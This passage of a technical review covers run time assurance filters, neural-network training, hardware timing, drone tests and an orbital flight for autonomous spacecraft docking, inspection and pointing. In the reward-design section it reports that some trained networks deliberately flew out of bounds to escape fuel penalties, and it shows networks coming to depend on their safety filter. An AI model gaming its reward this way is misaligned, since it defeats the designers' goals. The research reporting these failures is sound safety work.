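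In their overview of STARS, Hobbs and colleagues say they used a switching filter for constraints they could not express as barrier functions, such as the limit on total fuel use. No manoeuvre can recover spent fuel, so the satellite must switch while it still has enough to reach somewhere safe. The tutorial's satellite example therefore includes the remaining fuel in the state, along with position and velocity.

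### Allowing for disturbances

The filters described so far are designed for a vehicle that moves exactly as the model predicts. A robust filter adds an unknown disturbance to the model, such as drag or uneven thrust, and requires the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance up to a stated size. The condition is linear in the disturbance, so if the possible disturbances form a shape with flat sides and corners, checking the corners is enough to cover all of the infinitely many disturbances.

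In the docking illustration, if an unmodelled force of up to 0.002 N might push the deputy towards the chief, the filter would brake with 0.0086 N instead of 0.0066 N. It would brake harder even when the disturbance was absent, and allowing for large disturbances may leave the deputy little room to manoeuvre.

A disturbance turns the single simulated path into a spreading set of possible paths, so implicit filters need a further step. For many systems, a technique called mixed monotonicity can enclose this set in a box by simulating one system with twice as many variables. The method is cautious because the box is larger than the true set, but it is fast enough to use in flight. The STARS team also developed a version of the implicit active set invariance filter that remains safe under bounded disturbances.

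### Letting operators set the limits

The STARS team found that the RTA was easier for an operator to direct than the neural network. They had hoped to let operators change the relative importance of the network's goals during a mission, but the method was not mature enough. In the prototype interface, the operator adjusts the RTA in a settings window that has a tile for each constraint. The operator can drag a tile up or down to change the constraint's priority, switch the constraint on or off, or open the tile to enter a value such as a minimum distance. Help cards explain each value with diagrams, and a timeline is meant to show when the RTA intervened and why.

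The guarantee depends on the operator's settings. If someone enters too small a distance or switches off a constraint, the RTA will enforce the wrong limits. A new limit can also change the safe set, so an explicit filter may need a new formula before that limit is safe to use.

Experience with Auto GCAS suggests that operators need some control. Its requirements rank "do no harm" first and "do not interfere" second, ahead of preventing collisions. Pilots can choose smaller safety margins for low flying or turn the system off, and being able to turn it off made them trust it more. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch it off after a single unnecessary pull-up. A 1995 study investigated what counts as unnecessary by having pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should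 act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to avoid a crash.

No comparable evidence supports the satellite interface. Members of the US Space Force advised on its design, but as of January 2025 Hobbs and colleagues had not reported any study with operators.

### What the guarantee depends on

Besides an adequate model, an RTA filter needs accurate estimates of the vehicle's state. In the docking illustration, the deputy is only 0.0054 metres per second below its limit. If its sensors read 0.40 metres per second when the true speed is 0.41, it has already broken the limit without the filter detecting it. A failed sensor can have worse consequences. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a navigation failure must not cause Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the aircraft has separate checks for such failures.

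The vehicle must also be able to carry out the correction. If a thruster fails, the optimiser may find no command that meets the barrier condition, or may return one that the satellite cannot carry out. The tutorial therefore recommends a backup controller for when the optimiser finds no solution. The constraints also have to be the right ones, because a filter that enforces only the speed limit would let the deputy drift slowly into the chief's solar panel.

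A common objection to RTA is that the checker needs checking too. Advocates of switching filters answer that the checker should be simple, with plain switching rules and backup manoeuvres planned in advance. That argument counts against active set invariance filters, which have to solve an optimisation problem many times during a flight. The first standard for RTA in unmanned aircraft, from the standards body ASTM International, was based on the switching design, although a second version allowed for other designs. Defenders of the more complex filters rely on mathematical proofs that the algorithm is safe. Those proofs answer part of the objection, but engineers still have to verify the software that runs the algorithm.

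Hobbs and colleagues do not recommend RTA for every system, because it adds cost, parts that can fail, evidence for certifiers to examine and openings for cyberattack. They advise against it if a simple controller can do the job or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. It may also be unnecessary if a failure would endanger neither people nor the mission. By these criteria, the chain of five docking controllers with a complete proof might not need a filter if the deputy starts within 11 metres of the chief along each axis. A network that inspects a satellite in three dimensions has no such proof, and they consider RTA appropriate for this kind of controller.

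## Training neural-network controllers and testing them up to orbit

A filter can keep a deputy out of danger but cannot make it dock, so the network has to learn docking in training. What it learns depends on how the designers set up the simulation: where the deputy starts, what the network observes, which commands it can give and what earns a reward. In 2022 Ravaioli, Cunningham and colleagues, including Dunlap and Hobbs, published three such set-ups for docking as benchmarks. According to Hobbs and colleagues, these covered docking in two dimensions, in three dimensions, and by a satellite with fewer controls than directions in which it can move.

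### What the networks observe and what earns a reward

*Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2024) uses a three-dimensional version in which the deputy starts 100 to 150 metres from the chief. Every second, the network receives eight numbers: three for position, three for velocity, the current speed, and the speed limit at that distance. It then outputs a thrust along each axis. A run succeeds if the deputy comes within 10 metres of the chief at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and arriving faster counts as a crash.

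A network that starts with random commands would almost never dock, so a reward for docking alone would teach it very little. The designers therefore also reward progress at every step:

r = 2(e^(−ad) − e^(−ad′)), with a = ln 2 / 100

Here d is the distance to the chief in metres and d′ is the distance one step earlier. Moving a metre closer earns more near the chief than far away, and the approach from 100 metres to 10 earns about 0.87 in total. Docking adds 1 and crashing subtracts 1. Fuel use, speeding and time subtract small amounts.

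The docking distance was half a metre in the version that Mandal and colleagues verified, 10 metres here, and 20 metres in an earlier study of RTA, so success rates from different papers are not comparable.

The simpler version of the inspection task assumes that the deputy always points at the chief, a sphere with 99 points on its surface. The network receives the deputy's position and velocity, the Sun's angle, the number of points already inspected and the direction of the nearest cluster of uninspected points. It gives a new command every ten seconds. Each newly inspected point adds 0.1 to the reward. The penalty for using fuel starts very low and rises only while the network is inspecting more than 90 per cent of the points, so the network first learns to inspect and then to save fuel.

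*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) removed the assumption about pointing. Its network commands three thrusts and three torques, so it must turn the deputy as well as move it. The 100 points carry different weights according to their priority, and a run succeeds when the weights of the inspected points add up to 0.95 out of 1. The network receives 26 numbers, including the battery's charge and the temperature of one side of the satellite. Training went much better when the team expressed positions and velocities relative to the deputy's own axes, because otherwise the network had to learn how the deputy's orientation affects what its sensor can see.

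The team also had to change the reward. Early in training, some networks flew the deputy out of bounds because ending the run stopped the fuel penalties. To help correct this, the team added a small bonus for each step in the first 3,000 seconds. They also changed the final bonus so that a deputy that finishes its inspection loses a point instead of gaining one if its path would hit the chief within two days with its thrusters off.

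### Inspection with and without RTA

The team trained ten networks without RTA and ten with an active set invariance filter, then tested each on the same 100 starting states. The first three rows below show averages over the middle half of the runs, and the last two show averages over all of them.

| Measure | Without RTA | With RTA |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of inspected points | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| Time taken | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
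| Fuel, as total change in speed | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Time in breach of any constraint | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Time too close to the chief | 0.14% | 0% |

Both groups learned the task. With RTA the deputy used 46 per cent more fuel, but it never came too close to the chief. Without RTA, most breaches were of the speed limit that tightens near the chief. The few breaches with RTA happened when constraints conflicted, because the team had allowed some slack in every constraint except collision avoidance.

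The filter prevented crashes and flights out of bounds from the start of training, so even a spacecraft controlled by an untrained network stayed near the chief long enough to observe almost all the points.

Dunlap and colleagues tested each network in the same configuration it had trained in, so the second group had the filter on during both training and testing. The table therefore cannot show how much of that group's performance came from the networks' training and how much came from the filter. It also does not show how the first group would have performed with a filter added after training, which might have given most of the safety while using less fuel.

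### How a network comes to depend on its filter

Two years earlier, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) had tested networks with the filter on and off. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to find out which ones matter. The team had tried to reproduce published results in safe reinforcement learning, but almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the rival methods had equal starting conditions and tuning. They therefore trained 880 networks, in 88 configurations with ten random seeds each, to balance a pendulum and to dock in two and three dimensions. They compared four filter designs and two training algorithms, and ran each finished network 100 times in each condition.

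The results below are for two-dimensional docking with an explicit switching filter and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that updates the network in small steps. Hobbs's team used PPO in most of its later work.

| Training method | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps in breach, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking a limit | 67% | 68% | 1 of 759 |
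| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty when it intervenes | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Filter, training on the corrected command | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The networks in the third row still docked without the filter, but they broke a limit on two-thirds of their steps (last column). In training, the filter had enforced the limits without penalizing the network. For example, if the deputy is already at its speed limit and the network commands a full push, the filter brakes instead. The deputy docks safely, and the training algorithm credits the push with the good result because nothing in the data marks it as a mistake.

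Penalizing the network each time the filter intervenes supplies the missing information, because commands the filter leaves alone then receive more reward than commands it corrects. In the docking tasks the penalty was only 0.001 per intervention, but a run could last 1,000 steps, so a network that the filter corrected at every step could lose as much reward as it would gain from a successful docking.

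In two dimensions, the success rate of networks trained with an implicit switching filter and no penalty fell from 92 per cent to 34 when the team turned the filter off. With the penalty, the drop was smaller, from 73 per cent to 46. In three dimensions, networks trained with the penalty succeeded about 90 per cent of the time with or without the filter. Whether a network became dependent on the filter also varied with the random seed, so a developer has to test each finished network without it.

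The fifth method failed completely here, although it seems the most natural remedy because it teaches the network the command that the filter actually sent. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the constant corrections kept the network from exploring alternatives. Overall, they recommended training without a filter and penalising violations, or using a filter with a penalty if training itself must be safe. A crash in simulation damages nothing, so the first option is usually available. The other algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, rarely learned to dock with this filter under any method. The rewards had not been tuned for it, so the docking results are weak evidence about which algorithm suits RTA better.

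The 2024 inspection networks were not penalized when their filter intervened, so they may have depended on it. That would matter in a system like STARS, whose prototype interface lets an operator switch off a constraint.

*Learning When to Act* (2026), a more recent paper by another group, treats reliance on the filter as an advantage. Its controllers also choose how long to wait before the next command. Removing both the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait on pendulum, cart-pole and quadrotor tasks (from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for the cart-pole) and made control of the cart-pole and quadrotor much less accurate. The paper's explanation is that the network can use the safety the filter provides in operation. Because the experiment removed the filter and the penalty together, it does not show how much each contributed.

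### Thrusters that are on or off

Networks can usually choose any thrust within a range, but spacecraft designers tend to prefer thrusters that are either fully on or fully off. In the 2024 study of action choice, Hamilton and colleagues trained 480 networks to find out how limiting the choice of thrust affects performance. Some could choose any thrust, and others had between 3 and 101 evenly spaced options per axis, with a maximum thrust of either 0.1 or 1 newton.

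Having fewer thrust options makes it easier for a controller to choose zero thrust, which saves fuel. A random command has a 1 in 27 chance of being zero on all three axes when each axis has three options, but only about a one in a million chance when each has 101. For inspection, the best configuration was three options per axis with a maximum of 0.1 newtons. Lowering the maximum raised the success rate from 45 per cent to 100 even with continuous thrust.

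For docking, the team preferred continuous thrust with the same low maximum, which succeeded in 84 per cent of runs and used enough fuel for a velocity change of 11.6 metres per second. Two sets of fixed thrust levels, with extra options at low thrust, succeeded every time, but they used more fuel and the thrust kept jumping between values.

The team attributes the difference to the precision each task needs, since an inspecting deputy can follow a rough path at a distance. The duration of each command may also contribute. A 1-newton push changes the 12 kg deputy's speed by 0.83 metres per second over a ten-second inspection command, but by 0.083 metres per second over a one-second docking command.

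### Space processors and drones

A trained network must also run on a computer that can survive in orbit, and such computers are often years behind those on the ground. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, timed an inspection network and several filters on three commercial NVIDIA boards and one radiation-tolerant board, the Unibap iX10. These are the typical times in milliseconds:

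| Component, run alone | Commercial boards | Radiation-tolerant board |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.8–1.3 | about 0.025 |
| Explicit active set invariance filter | 2.8–6.9 | 0.12 |
| Implicit active set invariance filter | 5.6–35 | 0.5–5.6 |
| Discrete-time filter | 14–36 | 3.9–15 |

The radiation-tolerant board led partly because the team used C++ on it and Python, a slower language, on the others. The discrete-time filter checks the barrier condition at the predicted next state, which makes the optimisation harder.

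The team estimated that inspection needs at most ten commands a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. Typical times are well within that limit, but a controller also has to meet its deadline in the worst case. On the radiation-tolerant board, the discrete-time filter sometimes ran until the team's 60-second cutoff. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that every other configuration was fast enough, but they also measured an explicit filter that once took 148 milliseconds and an implicit one that once took 543. Both delays occurred among test states that might lie outside the safe set, where a late correction could do the most harm.

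These tests used unconnected states, and no simulation responded to the commands, so they show that the software runs fast enough but not that it controls the satellite well.

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues added physical motion to the tests in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) by flying quadrotors inside a cage at the Air Force Research Laboratory's site in New Mexico. A computer simulated the deputy's orbit, scaled its path down in space and time, and had a drone follow it while cameras tracked the drone's actual position. Drones never follow a path perfectly, and the scaling can turn an error of centimetres in the laboratory into one of metres in the simulated orbit. The tests therefore exposed the network to noise that was absent from its training.

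The team chose four of 20 trained networks, two that simply circled the chief and two that had earned the highest rewards, and flew them without further training. The team reports that the networks and the filter withstood the disturbances. All the experiments began from the same state, about 48 metres from the chief, so they covered few of the situations a deputy might encounter. A drone also has quite different dynamics from a satellite, and a second filter kept it from hitting the walls.

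### The satellite flight reported in 2026

The first result in orbit came from controlling which way a satellite pointed, a simpler task than docking or inspection. In their 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues describe a neural network that directed the orientation of a 6U CubeSat in low Earth orbit. Most of the team worked at The Aerospace Corporation, with partners at the Air Force Research Laboratory, the University of Dayton Research Institute and Texas A&M University. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. A satellite that turns the wrong way may lose power or contact with the ground, but these risks are easier to manage than those of flying close to another satellite.

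Santos, Binz and colleagues developed the network, building on the STARS research, and described its training in a 2026 paper on waypoint generation. The network issues attitude waypoints, which are orientations for the satellite to adopt. The satellite's conventional control system carries them out, so the network does not drive the reaction wheels itself.

Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simulations with textbook equations. A 2026 paper by Behrendt, Mangel and colleagues describes the stress testing, which combined two methods. Combinatorial testing tries chosen combinations of conditions, and adaptive stress testing uses earlier results to steer the search towards failures. The team then moved to a more detailed simulation of the satellite.

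The team then ran ten tests with the network on the flight processor, connected to that simulation so that each command affected the next observation. The developers found and corrected two faults. The network was sending waypoints too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and the waypoint calculation contained an error. Eight further tests added a twin of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove real reaction wheels. The team skipped tests with drones and robotic arms because the task did not involve new sensors.

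In orbit, the network kept the sensor on target until the Sun approached the chosen direction, then turned the sensor away. At about 1,250 seconds the pointing error exceeded its 30-degree limit, while the sensor stayed more than the required 45 degrees from the Sun. No controller can meet both limits when the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the chosen direction, and the network was right to give up pointing accuracy.

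The team also used the flight data to evaluate BetterNet, a watchdog that predicts trouble but does not change commands. BetterNet is a statistical model, fitted to simulated runs, that relates activity inside the network to the probability of meeting both requirements. The performance it predicted began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before pointing failed. By the model's own measure, the situation was similar to those in its simulated data, so the prediction did not rely on extrapolation. One correct warning cannot establish how often the watchdog would miss a failure or raise a false alarm. A simple geometric calculation might also have given the same notice, because the Sun's path is predictable.

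The satellite's orientation in ground tests and in flight typically differed by less than five degrees, with the largest gaps while the satellite settled after big turns. The team made these comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, because nobody can know those precisely days in advance. The close agreement is good evidence that the models represent the satellite well, but the team did not forecast this flight.

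Hobbs and colleagues left the performance of RTA to a later publication, so there is no published evidence from the flight yet on how a filter behaves in orbit. They also note that having access only to waypoints limits RTA to switching designs or methods that adjust the controller's target. The active set invariance filters from the inspection studies need access to lower-level commands.

The University of Würzburg had already reported an orbital test of a trained network in 2025. Its network controlled the satellite's attitude more directly, by commanding the reaction wheels and the magnetorquers, coils that turn a satellite by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field. The flight reported in 2026 added a conflict between the mission and a safety limit.

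### Judging readiness

Space agencies commonly rate the maturity of technology on a nine-level scale. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), presented at a 2023 conference, adapts this idea for autonomous systems. The work came from a partnership of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites. It uses two separate scales because operators may refuse to use a technically mature system, or favor one that isn't ready.

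The readiness scale runs from an idea at level 1 to successful missions in several programmes at level 9. Level 5 includes real-time tests on stand-ins such as drones, level 6 requires qualified software on relevant hardware, and level 7 requires a demonstration in the final environment or a close imitation of it. The trust scale depends on who finds the system's behaviour acceptable and understandable. This is first its designer, then a tester, then an operator from level 5, and the whole community of operators at level 9.

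By these criteria, the inspection controllers have much of the technical evidence for readiness level 5, though that level also requires an interface that lets operators confirm the system's behaviour. The attitude controller has the orbital demonstration that level 7 requires, but level 6 requires tests under abnormal conditions, and the team had not yet introduced deliberate faults into its hardware tests. On the trust scale, testers have flight results to judge, but the team reports no evaluation by operators, so the published evidence does not meet level 5.

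The scales leave much to judgement. Level 4 requires a "relatively small but sufficient" number of test scenarios but does not define "sufficient". The level 7 software description also repeats the one for early prototypes at level 3, although level 6 already requires flight-standard code. Hobbs and colleagues expected the trust criteria to need further research.

They also describe how a docking controller could be tested in orbit without an immediate risk of collision. A real satellite would first manoeuvre relative to a chief simulated on the ground. Two real satellites could then fly 50 kilometres apart while their software treated the distance as one kilometre. They would approach each other only after that test.
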